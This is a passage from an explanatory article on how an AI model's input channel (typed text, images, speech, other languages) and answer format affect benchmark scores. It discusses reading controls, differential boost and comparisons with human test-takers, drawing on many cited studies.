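| Succeeds on different items in each | The model can do more than either score suggests | Whether the pattern survives repeated runs |

People are most likely to misread a result when a model fails in both channels. Suppose a model can't count the letters in a word, whether the word arrives as typed text or as a picture. These failures don't show that it can't count, because typed text reaches the model as tokens, not letters, and the picture may be too small for it to make the letters out. Testers can use easy items, such as asking the model to spell out the word, to check whether it can identify the letters. With pictures, they can also use a *reading control*, in which the model transcribes the input and then answers from its own transcript.

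Two scores alone don't show how often the last outcome in the table occurs. Suppose a second model gets 180 of the 500 items right in both versions, 180 only from text and 140 only from images. It scores 72% on text and 64% on images, the same as the model in the worked example, so the gap is again 8 points. But it solves every item in at least one version, while the other model fails 120 items in both. The tester therefore needs to publish all four counts or the result for every item. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* publishes the result for every item for all 19 of its models.

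On SEAM, GPT-5 scored 80.4% from text and 63.2% from images. It gave the same answer in both versions to 62.7% of the questions. Two test-takers with those scores who answered independently would agree on about 53%, if their wrong answers were spread evenly across the three wrong options. All 21 models that Tang and colleagues tested fell well short of full agreement, and most were close to the level expected by chance.

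An average over subjects can also hide large differences between them. GPT-5 scored 17 points higher with text than with images overall, but the gap was 46 points in music (80.6% against 34.3%), and in chess it scored 3.6 points higher with images. Chance could well explain a 3.6-point difference on 800 chess questions, but not the music gap.

### Differential boost

If a model scores higher on the typed version of a test, that version may have removed an obstacle, or it may simply be easier. Education researchers face the same question when schools give pupils with disabilities extra time or read the questions aloud to them. One way to tell is to make the same change for pupils without disabilities. If the change removes an obstacle, it should help the pupils who face that obstacle more than it helps the others, a difference researchers call a *differential boost*.

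Suppose extra time raises the average score from 50% to 65% among pupils with a reading disability and from 70% to 73% among other pupils. The first group gains 12 points more than the second, and this difference, called the differential boost, supports giving the first group extra time. If both groups gain 15 points, the original time limit was probably too tight for everyone, and giving extra time to only one group would be unfair.

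Studies of test accommodations in schools have had mixed results. *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, a literature review, found no consistent pattern across most kinds of accommodation, although extra time fairly consistently helped students with disabilities more than other students. In a study described in Education Week's *Report Roundup* (2010), Jennifer Randall and George Engelhard concluded that reading a reading test aloud to students may be valid for younger students with disabilities but may give older ones an unfair advantage.

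To use the design on AI, a tester needs one model that has trouble with the channel and one that does not, and must establish this separately from the scores being compared. Suppose one model transcribes 70% of algebra screenshots correctly and another 99%. If typed questions raise the first model's algebra score by 20 points and the second's by 1, that is good evidence that reading was the obstacle. If both gain 20 points, something else about the typed version must be helping. The comparison fails if the second model's algebra score is already close to 100% with screenshots, because it has little room to improve.

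The term "differential boost" doesn't seem to be common in AI testing, but *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) reports something close to it. The study compared loosely worded prompts with structured ones that spell out what the user wants. Averaged over Chinese, English and Japanese, Google's Gemini, the weakest of the three models, gained 4.6 times as much from the structure as Claude did. The study attributes this to stronger models being able to work out the user's intention from a few hints. That is plausible, but a model with a low score also has more room to improve, and the pattern doesn't hold in English, where GPT-4o gained slightly more than Gemini.

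### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more ambitious design in 1959. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and calculate the correlation between every pair of measurements. The resulting table is called a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

For example, a tester could give 30 models an algebra test and a history test, each as text and as images. If the tests measure what they should, models that do well on algebra as text should also do well on algebra as images. That correlation should be higher than the one between algebra as text and history as images, which share neither subject nor channel. It should also be higher than the correlation between algebra as text and history as text. If it isn't, the scores depend at least as much on how well a model handles the channel as on what it knows about the subject.

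Several groups have used or adapted the matrix for language models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies it to 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts do. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports the full set of comparisons for models that play characters with given personalities. Different methods of measuring the same trait agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.73. But in 29% of the 360 tests, the correlation between methods was no higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method, so the choice of method still had a considerable influence.

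Other results were worse. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automatic methods of psychological profiling and found an average correlation of only 0.06 between their measurements of the same trait. According to the study, neither method mixes up different traits, but with so little agreement there is no good reason to think they measure the same thing.

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes treating direct questions, paraphrases and questions in another language as the methods. In its example, a model handles Bengali idioms well when questioned in English and badly when questioned in Bengali, and the paper concludes that the model's apparent understanding came from the English. That conclusion is premature, because the model may understand the idioms but read Bengali poorly, in which case the Bengali score understates what the model knows.

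The matrix can't reveal a loss that all models share equally, because correlations depend on how models' scores compare with each other, not on how high they are. If every model lost exactly 20 points when the questions were presented as images, the two versions would correlate perfectly, and only the channel gap would show that the image test understated every model.

### Comparing models with people

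Matching is even harder when comparing a model with a person. A well-known dispute over grammar shows how much the conditions can matter, although the models involved are long out of date.

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the verb "holds" must agree with "man", even though the plural "cabinets" is closer and the plural "keys" comes first. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, gave four versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 the beginnings of such sentences and checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the correct verb form. The models were almost perfect when no words separated "man" and "holds". With three words in between, they did worse than chance on sentences with this pattern of plural, singular and plural nouns.

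The comparison with people relied on an earlier experiment by Lakretz and other colleagues, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Sixty-one Italian psychology students looked for errors in Italian sentences. They received instructions, did 40 practice trials at the start of each of two sessions, and learned after every trial whether they had been right. The GPT-2 models got no instructions, examples or feedback. Even with this help, the students did only marginally better than chance on the hardest kind of sentence.

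The researcher Andrew Lampinen replied by giving models something comparable to the students' training. Lappin (2026) recounts in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that Lampinen tested two sizes of a model called Chinchilla and put two or eight example sentences before each question. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and the larger one beat them on almost every kind of sentence. Both improved further with eight. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and, as Millière reports, found that even after training, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure.

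Lampinen changed the model as well as the conditions, so the examples may not explain the whole improvement. But size alone doesn't explain it, because GPT-3, which is larger than either Chinchilla model, also failed to beat chance on the hard sentences without examples. His result is strong evidence against the claim that this kind of model is fundamentally unable to handle such sentences.

Lampinen's result is weaker evidence that models are better than people at handling nested sentences. The students saw one word at a time, each for a quarter of a second, and could not look back, whereas a language model has access to all the earlier words when it predicts the verb. Lampinen corrected a mismatch that favoured people but not this one, which favours models.

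Later work shows how much rereading can affect human scores. Dentella and colleagues had reported in 2024 that people understood short, confusing English statements better than language models did. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, gave the same statements to 120 people. Those who could reread the statement while answering got 85.2% right, compared with 73.0% for those who could not. GPT-4 had scored 81%, between the two groups.

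Goldberg and colleagues prefer the condition without rereading because it is closer to ordinary comprehension. Allowing rereading seems fairer, though, because the statement stays in the model's input while it answers. With rereading, people scored slightly higher than GPT-4. The choice of condition no longer affects the ranking of the best models on this test, because OpenAI's newer o1 got everything right.

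Researchers still use nested sentences as a test. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) used deeper nesting and found that models did worse as the depth increased. Equal conditions don't always favour the models. Lappin describes an experiment by Ilinykh and colleagues in which five models wrote stories about sequences of film images, following the same instructions that people had followed. On a combined measure of how coherent the stories were, people scored 0.50 and the best models 0.45. When both got a longer prompt, the scores were closer, at 0.48 and 0.46.

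Testers often can't rerun the human experiment and have to use published results. It is then safer to compare how scores change between conditions than to compare overall scores. *CogBattery* (2026) gives 54 models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compares their results with published human data, condition by condition. If the text version lowers a model's score by ten points in every condition, the overall score is misleading, but the difference between an easy and a hard condition can still be compared with the difference in people. This comparison fails if the text version lowers scores more in one condition than in the other.

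## Testing the input: text, images, speech and languages

A model that does worse on a picture of a maths problem than on the typed problem may have misread the picture, or it may have read the picture correctly and then solved the problem less well. A reading control can separate these two causes by having the model copy out the problem from the picture and then solve it from its own copy.

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) ran the cleanest experiment of this kind in *Seeing Isn't Enough*. They made an image of each of the 500 maths problems in MATH-500, with black letters on a white background. Four small models then solved the problems from typed text, from the image, and from their own transcript of the image. The models were always told to show step-by-step working, and each score is an average over three runs.

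### Splitting the gap

The three scores divide the channel gap into two parts:

text − image = (text − transcript) + (transcript − image)

This holds for any three scores, because the transcript score cancels out. The difference between the text and transcript scores is the loss from reading, since the model works from typed words in both cases but the transcript may contain its reading mistakes. The difference between the transcript and image scores is the loss from working directly from the image.

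Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.5% from text, 76.4% from its transcripts of the images and 70.9% from the images themselves. Having to read the text in the images therefore didn't lower its score (the 0.9-point gain from transcripts could easily be chance), but working directly from the images lowered it by about 5.5 points compared with the transcripts. The other models show the same pattern. The last two columns are calculated from the unrounded scores.

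| Model | Text | Own transcript | Image | Lost in reading | Lost after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 | −2.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 64.8 | 58.3 | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 | −0.9 | 5.5 |

Lau and colleagues add that Qwen3-VL-8B had correctly transcribed 92% of the problems it got wrong from images. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model transcribed 484 of all 500 problems correctly (97%), so most transcripts would be correct in almost any group of its answers. It also gets about 122 problems wrong from typed text, so most of the 144 it got wrong from images were probably too hard for it in any form. Only 11 of those 144 had a faulty transcript, which is stronger evidence. Even if misreading caused all 11 failures, it lowered the model's score by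 only 2.2 points.

That estimate assumes that the model reads an image as carefully when solving the problem in it as when copying it. The transcripts can't confirm this because they come from a separate run, but some of the published answers suggest it. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B had to solve 3²ˣ + 19 = 10ˣ from an image, it copied the equation correctly, tried logarithms without success and answered 1. Given the equation as text, it tried x = 1, which failed, and then found that x = 2 makes both sides 100.

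Part of the loss after reading may come from how models state their answers rather than from their reasoning. Given an image of the question "What power of 4 is equal to 8?", Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly worked out 3/2 but gave 4^(3/2) as its final answer.

Models start to lose points in reading when the images are harder to read. With square images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B transcribed 87% of the problems correctly, down from 93%, and lost 2.9 points in reading and 12.9 afterwards. With white letters on a square black background, Qwen3-VL-8B's total gap grew to 13.1 points, of which only 1.5 came from reading.

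### Models that stop showing their working

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reading, Not Thinking* that the loss after reading occurs because models write out less reasoning when the question is an image. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% from text and 30.7% from images. It scored 94.8% when it answered from its own transcript of the images, so here too, reading caused no loss. But across the tests, its answers averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images, which is too few for several steps of arithmetic.

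Sun and colleagues also sorted 4,195 wrong answers by type. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors with text input and 16.7% with image input, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the model chose the right method but did the arithmetic without writing out the steps.

This explanation can't account for the results of Lau and colleagues. In their experiment, the same Qwen3-VL-8B wrote slightly more for images than for text (985 tokens against 949 on average) and still scored about 5 points lower on images. The prompts probably explain the difference between the two studies. Lau and colleagues asked for step-by-step working. Sun and colleagues asked the model to put only its final answer between two tags and did not mention working, and the model showed its working for typed problems but not for images.

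So the two studies seem to have found different losses: a very large one that comes from skipping the working, and a smaller one that remains when the model does the working. Adding the request for step-by-step working to the GSM8K images would test this. If this explanation is right, the model should regain most of the 63 points.

The smaller loss is harder to explain. Lau and colleagues told the models to describe the image before solving the problem. This closed the gap for Qwen2.5-VL-3B but changed the other three models' scores by less than half a point. They also gave the models the typed problem and the image together, and all four did worse than with the typed problem alone. Misreading the image can't explain that, because the models still had the typed problem. However, the prompt called the typed problem a "description" of the image, which may have steered the models towards the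 image.

### Did the models have the ability?

Both teams then trained models to do better on images. If a little training raises a model's image score to the level of its typed-text score, and the typed-text score doesn't improve, the model probably had the ability already.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to reproduce its own correct solutions to typed problems when shown images of the same problems. On new GSM8K problems, its score rose from 30.7% to 92.7% with images and from 93.6% to 94.1% with text. The training took about two hours on a single processor. This is strong evidence that the original image score understated what the model could do, because the model learned from its own solutions and barely improved on typed problems.

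Lau and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train models on problems that the model had solved from text but not from images. Training with images raised Qwen3-VL-8B's image score from 70.9% to 82.4%, well above its original text score, so it must also have become better at maths. Training on typed versions of the same problems raised its image score to 79.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from practice at maths, and only about 3 points from practice with images. Images mattered more for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose score rose from 39.9% to 58.8% with image training and to 45.9% with typed training.

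Lau and colleagues took the trained Qwen3-VL-8B's internal representations of the images and inserted them into the untrained model, which raised its score to 75.2%, almost exactly its text score. This suggests that the smaller loss arises from how the untrained model represents images internally, although the inserted representations may also have carried some of what the trained model had learned about maths.

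### When the controls go wrong

The split is reliable only if the transcript and the text score are. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Sun and colleagues found that InternVL3-8B scored 92.2% from text, 90.3% from images and only 70.7% from its own transcripts. The formula gives a loss of 21.5 points in reading and a gain of 19.5 points afterwards. But a model that misread so many questions couldn't have answered 90% correctly from the images. The transcripts must have left out something the model used when it had the image, perhaps some of the answer options.

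Computer code shows this more clearly. Several models scored zero on a Python programming test when they worked from their own transcripts of the images, although they solved many of the problems directly from the images. Sun and colleagues think the transcripts lost the indentation, which affects meaning in Python. If the transcript score is well below the image score, the tester should read some transcripts before judging how well the model reads.

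The text score can be misleading too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 19.5% on typed GSM8K problems and 24.8% on images of them, so the images do not seem to have lowered its score. But both scores must greatly understate what the model can do, since it solved 64% of the harder MATH-500 problems in tests by Lau and colleagues. The GSM8K scores were probably low because the prompt did not ask the model to show its working.

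Where the instruction appears can matter more than whether the problem is typed or shown as an image. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 95.1% on typed GSM8K problems and 94.9% when the problem and the instruction were both in the image. When the instruction was typed and only the problem was in the image, it scored 4.5%. A tester who had tried only that last image format would have wrongly attributed the 91-point drop to the use of an image.

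### Pictures in place of words

An image of text contains the same words as the typed version. *TokenSwap* makes a bigger change by replacing words such as "cards" or "gas tank" with pictures of those things and leaving the rest of the sentence as text. It has 1,516 multiple-choice questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models did worse with the pictures, by 19.6 points on average. The losses ranged from 4.2 points, for Google's Gemini-3-Flash, to 47.4 points.

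Two controls on nine of the models help to explain the loss. To test whether the many tokens that pictures add were themselves a distraction, the researchers restored the words and added blank white images of the same size. Every score stayed within a point of the text score. They also replaced each word with an image of the word itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 98.0% from text, 97.6% with images of the words and 90.3% with pictures of the things the words named. Seven of the nine models followed this pattern, which means that most of their loss came from working out what the pictures showed rather than from receiving information as an image.

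The other two models were among the weakest. LLaVA-OV-7B scored 71.0% with text, 31.5% with images of words and 30.1% with pictures. It apparently struggled mainly with reading words in images, so the same gap can have different causes in different models.

Some of the loss may come from ambiguous pictures. Two people tried to identify 213 of the pictures, choosing from four options for each, and got only 92% and 89% right, even though the wrong options were often easy to rule out. With 4.6 pictures per question, mistakes at that rate would affect at least a third of the questions if they were spread evenly. But the mistakes were concentrated in specialist subjects such as virology, and a model can use the rest of the sentence to work out what a picture means. Still, a model shouldn't lose credit for failing to guess the meaning of an ambiguous picture.

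The choice of questions also affects the size of the gap. The researchers kept only questions that an older model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, answered correctly from the text and from captions of the pictures, but not with the words deleted. When they used GPT-5-mini to select questions instead, nine models ranked in the same order, but Gemini-3-Flash's gap rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points. So the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

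If a model answers a typed question correctly but fails when the same question uses a picture, it has the relevant knowledge. The picture score hides that knowledge, but it also shows a real weakness at recognising things in pictures. A tester interested in history or physics should therefore disregard the picture score, but it matters for a product that answers questions about photographs.

### What makes the gap grow, shrink or reverse

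Lau and colleagues tested three newer models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and found a larger gap on the harder questions. When the questions were shown as images, the models lost an average of 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The tests had no transcript condition, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from reading the images.

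But all three models scored about 96% or more on the typed maths problems, which left few problems hard enough for the image to make a difference. Images did more harm on the easier test if harm is measured by the proportional increase in wrong answers. Gemma's share of wrong answers rose from 3.3% to 6.0% on MATH-500, an increase of about four fifths, and from 23.9% to 34.0% on GPQA Diamond, an increase of about two fifths. The pattern was the same for the other two models.

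Difficulty also did not predict the gaps that Sun and colleagues found. The largest gaps were on GSM8K, the school word problems, where skipping the working hurts accuracy especially. But when GPT-5.2 received everything as an image, it stayed within about 2 points of its text score on GSM8K, GPQA and two other tests.

Some models' accuracy depends heavily on the style of the image. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font shifted accuracy by up to 47 points, and that a handwriting font lowered it most. Most models still performed well with images at half the original resolution, but did much worse below that. In *TokenSwap*, scores were 4.6 points lower with pictures found online than with generated ones, which tend to show the object without clutter. The gap also grew with the number of pictures, from 13.5 points with one to around 20 with several. Adding more blank images did not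 widen it.

Models trained to reason at length before answering tend to have a smaller gap. In *TokenSwap*, reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average and other models lost 25.5. Reasoning models also tend to be stronger in other ways, so it is more useful to compare two versions of the same model. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 18.4 points and its reasoning version lost 10.9. Simply asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed results, widening the gap by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowing it by about as much for the 8B model. This fits the view that most models do worse in *TokenSwap* because they have trouble recognising the pictures, rather than because they don't write out their reasoning.

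Images can also be the better channel. Sun and colleagues asked models questions about scientific articles, giving them either the plain text or images of the original pages. They left out questions that depended on tables or figures. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from text and 77.3% from the page images, and the other four models also did better with images. Scores were lower with new images made from the plain text than with the original pages. Sun and colleagues suggest that the original pages worked better because the models had seen many like them in training. The layout may also make it easier to find the right passage in a long article.

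They found the opposite for GPT-5.2 on Wikipedia pages, where its score fell from 97.5% with text to 71.7% with screenshots. However, this test had only 100 questions, and the wording of the pages had changed since the typed passages were collected. The two versions therefore didn't properly match, and the 26-point drop can't be attributed to the input channel alone.

A large gap on one test doesn't imply a large gap on another, so a tester can't measure a model's "image penalty" once and apply it to other tests. Eight models took both *TokenSwap* and SEAM, the benchmark that uses chess, chemistry, music and networks. Models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other, but the sizes of their gaps were unrelated (a correlation of −0.03).

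### Speech

In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted 115 competition maths problems to be read aloud. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 74.8% of them as text, while its voice model GPT-realtime solved 6.1% as speech. But GPT-4o, an older OpenAI text model, solved only 10.4% as text, so most of the 69-point gap may reflect the models' reasoning ability rather than the use of speech. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't isolate the effect of speech. It does show how much worse a user's results would have been on these problems if they had talked to OpenAI's voice model instead of typing to its best text model.

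Lin and colleagues also built a voice system around GPT-5. One program transcribed the question, GPT-5 solved it, and another model turned the solution into a spoken explanation. This system scored 59.1%, 15.7 points below GPT-5 alone. Lin and colleagues attribute much of this loss to the explaining model, which played no part in understanding the spoken question.

Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, made a properly matched comparison by giving the same open models the same questions as text and as speech. On four reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7% from text and 59.9% from speech. When a separate program transcribed the speech first, it scored 67.4%. By the formula above, transcription accounts for 5.3 points of the gap between text and speech, and working directly from speech accounts for the other 7.5, although the transcripts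 also changed the format of the questions.

On a spoken test of general knowledge, the model did worse when the speech was transcribed first. It scored 73.5% from text, 70.2% from speech and 59.2% from the transcripts. In a sample of the transcripts, only about 3% of the words were wrong. Either those words were important, or the transcripts lacked something else, such as clear labels for the answer options.

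Most of the loss on the reasoning tasks came from one task, "web of lies". In it, each person in a chain says whether another person lies or tells the truth, and the model must decide whether the last one is truthful. Qwen2.5-Omni got 89.6% right from text and 52.0% from speech, about what it would get by guessing. On the other three tasks, it lost between 0 and 8 points.

*Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern for a Qwen model and Microsoft's Phi-4, and attributes it to trouble keeping track of who said what. To test this, the researchers used a prompt that made the models list the people involved. Phi-4's score rose by 24.4 points with speech and fell by 4.4 with text, while Qwen's rose by 16.4 with speech and 8.8 with text. This is a differential boost, because the prompt helped more with speech, where the supposed obstacle was. The models could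 follow such a chain in text, so the spoken version hid at least part of that ability, and the prompt didn't recover all of what was hidden.

Raw percentages on these tasks overstate performance, because always giving the most common answer to each of the four tasks scores 53.7%, according to *Is Text All You Need?* (2026). Qwen2.5-Omni beat this baseline by 19 points with text but by only about 6 with speech, so it lost around two thirds of its advantage. The researchers also checked whether their own speech model used the audio. It scored 57.9% when it received the question in both speech and writing, and about 55% when they replaced the audio but kept the written question. The model had barely used the audio, so the test was a poor measure of its understanding of speech.

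The models' internal states give some support to the idea that they often take in the words and lose points later. Hsu and colleagues found that in two of the four models, the internal states for spoken and typed questions became similar halfway through processing, then diverged as the model settled on an answer. In a third model, Qwen2-Audio, they were never very similar, so its problem may start earlier. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) shows that researchers can read a rough transcript from the internal states of some speech models. It leaves open whether the remaining gap comes from errors in that transcript, the processing needed to produce it, or speech input being much longer than text.

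For some questions, text is the unsuitable input. Hsu and colleagues also used questions whose answers can depend on stress, pauses or emotion in the voice. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34 points higher with the audio than with text alone, partly because it formatted its answers better. The text left out information that the question required, so this doesn't show that speech helps the model to reason. A voice model that ignores a speaker's tone lacks an ability that typed tests can't measure. "Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen" (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou) tested four commercial voice systems on tasks of this kind. Liberman (2026) draws attention to the study in *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*.

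The gap between typed and spoken reasoning scores has shrunk quickly. *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes Big Bench Audio as 1,000 reasoning questions read by 23 synthetic voices. In 2024, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio*, GPT-4o scored 92% on the typed version, while its voice counterpart scored 66% with spoken questions and answers. The score was 74% with typed questions and spoken answers, so speaking the answer appeared to lower the score more than hearing the question did. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.6%, according to an Artificial Analysis post collected on the site backlist.

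This shows that low scores like those from 2024 and 2025 don't reflect a basic limit of speech. It doesn't prove that the 2024 voice model had a hidden ability, because GPT-Realtime-2 is a different model. Settings also matter. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* notes that users can choose how much GPT-Realtime-2 reasons, and that the default is low so that it responds quickly. A test at the default setting measures what most callers will get, which may be well below the best the model can do.

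### Less-used languages

A question in Bengali tests a model's Bengali as well as its knowledge of the subject. Language models learn from far more English than Bengali, and they often need more tokens for a sentence in a less-used language than for the same sentence in English. A low score could therefore come from poor knowledge of the subject or from difficulty reading, reasoning or answering in Bengali.

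The reading control works here too, with translation in place of transcription. The tester gives the model questions in Bengali, the same questions in English, and the model's own English translations of the Bengali. Suppose it scores 50%, 72% and 68% respectively. It loses 4 points in translation and another 18 by working directly in Bengali. It evidently understands most of the questions and knows the answers, so the Bengali score understates what it can do. If it scored only 52% from its own translations, it would probably be reading Bengali badly. The Bengali score would still understate its knowledge of the subject, but it would also reflect that weakness.

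A variant of this check for the Bengali idioms in *Coordinates of Capability* would leave the idioms in Bengali and put everything else in English. This would help show whether the model failed to understand the idioms or only the questions around them.

Matching is harder for languages than for images of text. A translator can make a question easier by explaining an idiom, or spoil it by giving two answer options the same meaning, so someone who knows both languages should check every translated question. The test should also include questions written in Bengali first, because translations from English favour subjects that English texts cover well. If the aim is to find out whether a service will work for people who speak only Bengali, the 50% is the right score to report, however well the model does in English.

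### Letters and tokens

GPT-3 received the word "linguistics" as three tokens: "ling", "u" and "istics". To count the letter *i* in the word, a model must have learned how each token is spelled, and then add one, zero and two. A model that gets this wrong may be unable to count, may not know the spelling, or may have both abilities but fail to combine them.

Three short tests can separate these possibilities. In the first, the tester asks the question in the usual way. In the second, the tester puts spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. In the third, the tester asks the model only to spell the word, to check whether it can read the letters. If the model can count the separated letters but can't spell the word, it can count but doesn't know the spelling. If it can do both but still fails on the whole word, the usual question understates its ability, and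 it should succeed when asked to spell the word before counting. If it fails even with separated letters, the tokens aren't the main problem. The tester can then ask it to count how often "red" occurs in a list of colours, to see whether it has difficulty with counting in general.

Separating the letters spells the word out for the model, so success with them is evidence that it can count letters, but not that it can spell. A company that wants a model to proofread text or solve crosswords needs it to handle ordinary words, so failure on whole words is a limitation for that purpose. "Strawberry" became such a well-known example that a model could have memorised the number of *r*s, so a tester should use many less familiar examples, including invented words.

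Tokens can also be wrongly blamed for a model's failures. The letter-string puzzles had spaces between their letters, so how words break into tokens is unlikely to explain why GPT-4 failed them.

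## Testing the output: the form the answer must take

A model can read a question correctly, work out the answer and still be marked wrong because of how it has to respond. Tests of grammar show this well, because researchers can test for the same knowledge with or without asking the model a question.

### Two ways to test grammar

Hu and Levy (2023), *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, includes the sentence pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The obvious test is to show a model both sentences, ask which is better English, and tell it to reply with 1 or 2.

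The other test compares the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences, without asking it a question. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so a tester can multiply the probabilities of a sentence's tokens to get the probability of the whole sentence. Suppose that after "Every child" the model gives "has" a probability of 4% and "have" 0.5%, and that "studied" is equally likely after both. The correct sentence is then eight times as likely as the other, so the model gets the point. The model doesn't have to interpret the phrase "better English" or turn a preference into a number.

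Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models, the newest from the GPT-3.5 series. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the higher score. Models that beat chance when asked directly scored higher when the question showed both sentences than when it showed one and asked for a yes or no. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer questions about grammar is not conclusive evidence that it hasn't learned the grammar.

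The same issue came up in a dispute over a 2023 study by Dentella, Günther and Leivada, who asked models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. The models tended to answer yes, and the researchers concluded that the models couldn't tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. By this measure, the models scored at or near 100% on every construction except deeply nested clauses, on which people had scored only 47.1%.

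The form of the answer also differed, because people had pressed one of two keys while the models had replied in their own words. When the models got the same instructions as the people, to answer C for correct or N for not correct, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people did. Two older models stayed near chance. So testers could still ask the newer models the question, as long as they changed the form of the answer.

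Comparing probabilities can also mislead, because a sentence can be improbable for what it says. "The archer released the interview" is grammatical, but people are unlikely to write it. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) warns that tests with loosely matched pairs can therefore underestimate a model's knowledge of grammar. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which most commercial models don't provide.

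### Weaker models lose more

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, made a broader argument from results like these. Developmental psychologists have long known that a young child may fail a test because of its auxiliary demands, such as understanding the question or remembering several things at once, and that older children cope with these better. Hu and Frank predicted that auxiliary demands would likewise lower weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores. They tested this in four domains, using a more demanding and a less demanding way to answer in each.

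| Domain | Example | More demanding | Less demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | Complete a grid of digits | Write the missing digits | Give the right option the highest probability |
| Reflection | A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more. What does the coat cost? | Write the answer | Give $1.50 a higher probability than the tempting $3 |
| Word prediction | Supply the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Give the word a high probability straight after the passage |
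| Grammar | "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "that chairs" | Say which sentence is more grammatical | Give the correct sentence a higher probability |

The experiments used 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. This trend was statistically significant in every domain except reflection, but in one model family, Pythia, the gap stayed roughly the same across sizes.

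Hu and Frank measured the gap on logarithmic scales rather than in percentage points. For word prediction, they compared the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the right word. For the other domains, they used *log odds*, which turn a score *p* into ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). On this scale, the difference between 50% and 60% is 0.41, and the difference between 80% and 90% is 0.81. A gap in percentage points has to shrink as both scores approach 100%. Log odds stretch the top of the scale, so a shrinking gap in log odds is better evidence that stronger models cope better with the demand.

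Training had a similar effect to size. Hu and Frank tested one model, OLMo 7B, on analogies and word prediction at ten stages of its training. In both domains, the model did well earlier in training when tested with the less demanding method. A tester who used only the more demanding method would have concluded that the abilities appeared later than they did.

The reflection results are a reason for caution, because small models earned points for correct answers they would never have written. They gave the correct price a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave some other, odd answer a much higher probability than either.

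### Newer models

In larger models, the advantage can reverse. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on English grammar. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, while larger ones did better when asked about grammar directly. The two methods also disagreed about which items a model knew. Their agreement was only about 0.25 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect. Song and colleagues suggest a model may use different knowledge to answer questions about language than to produce it.

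*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) extended the comparison to 101 languages and about 121,000 sentence pairs. These are the average scores of the largest model tested in each family, after further training to follow instructions. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Comparing probabilities | Asking | Channel gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79.2 | 57.3 | 21.9 |
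| TinyAya 3.35B | 74.6 | 54.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 78.1 | 68.7 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 74.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 82.4 | 80.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1 | 82.3 | −6.2 |

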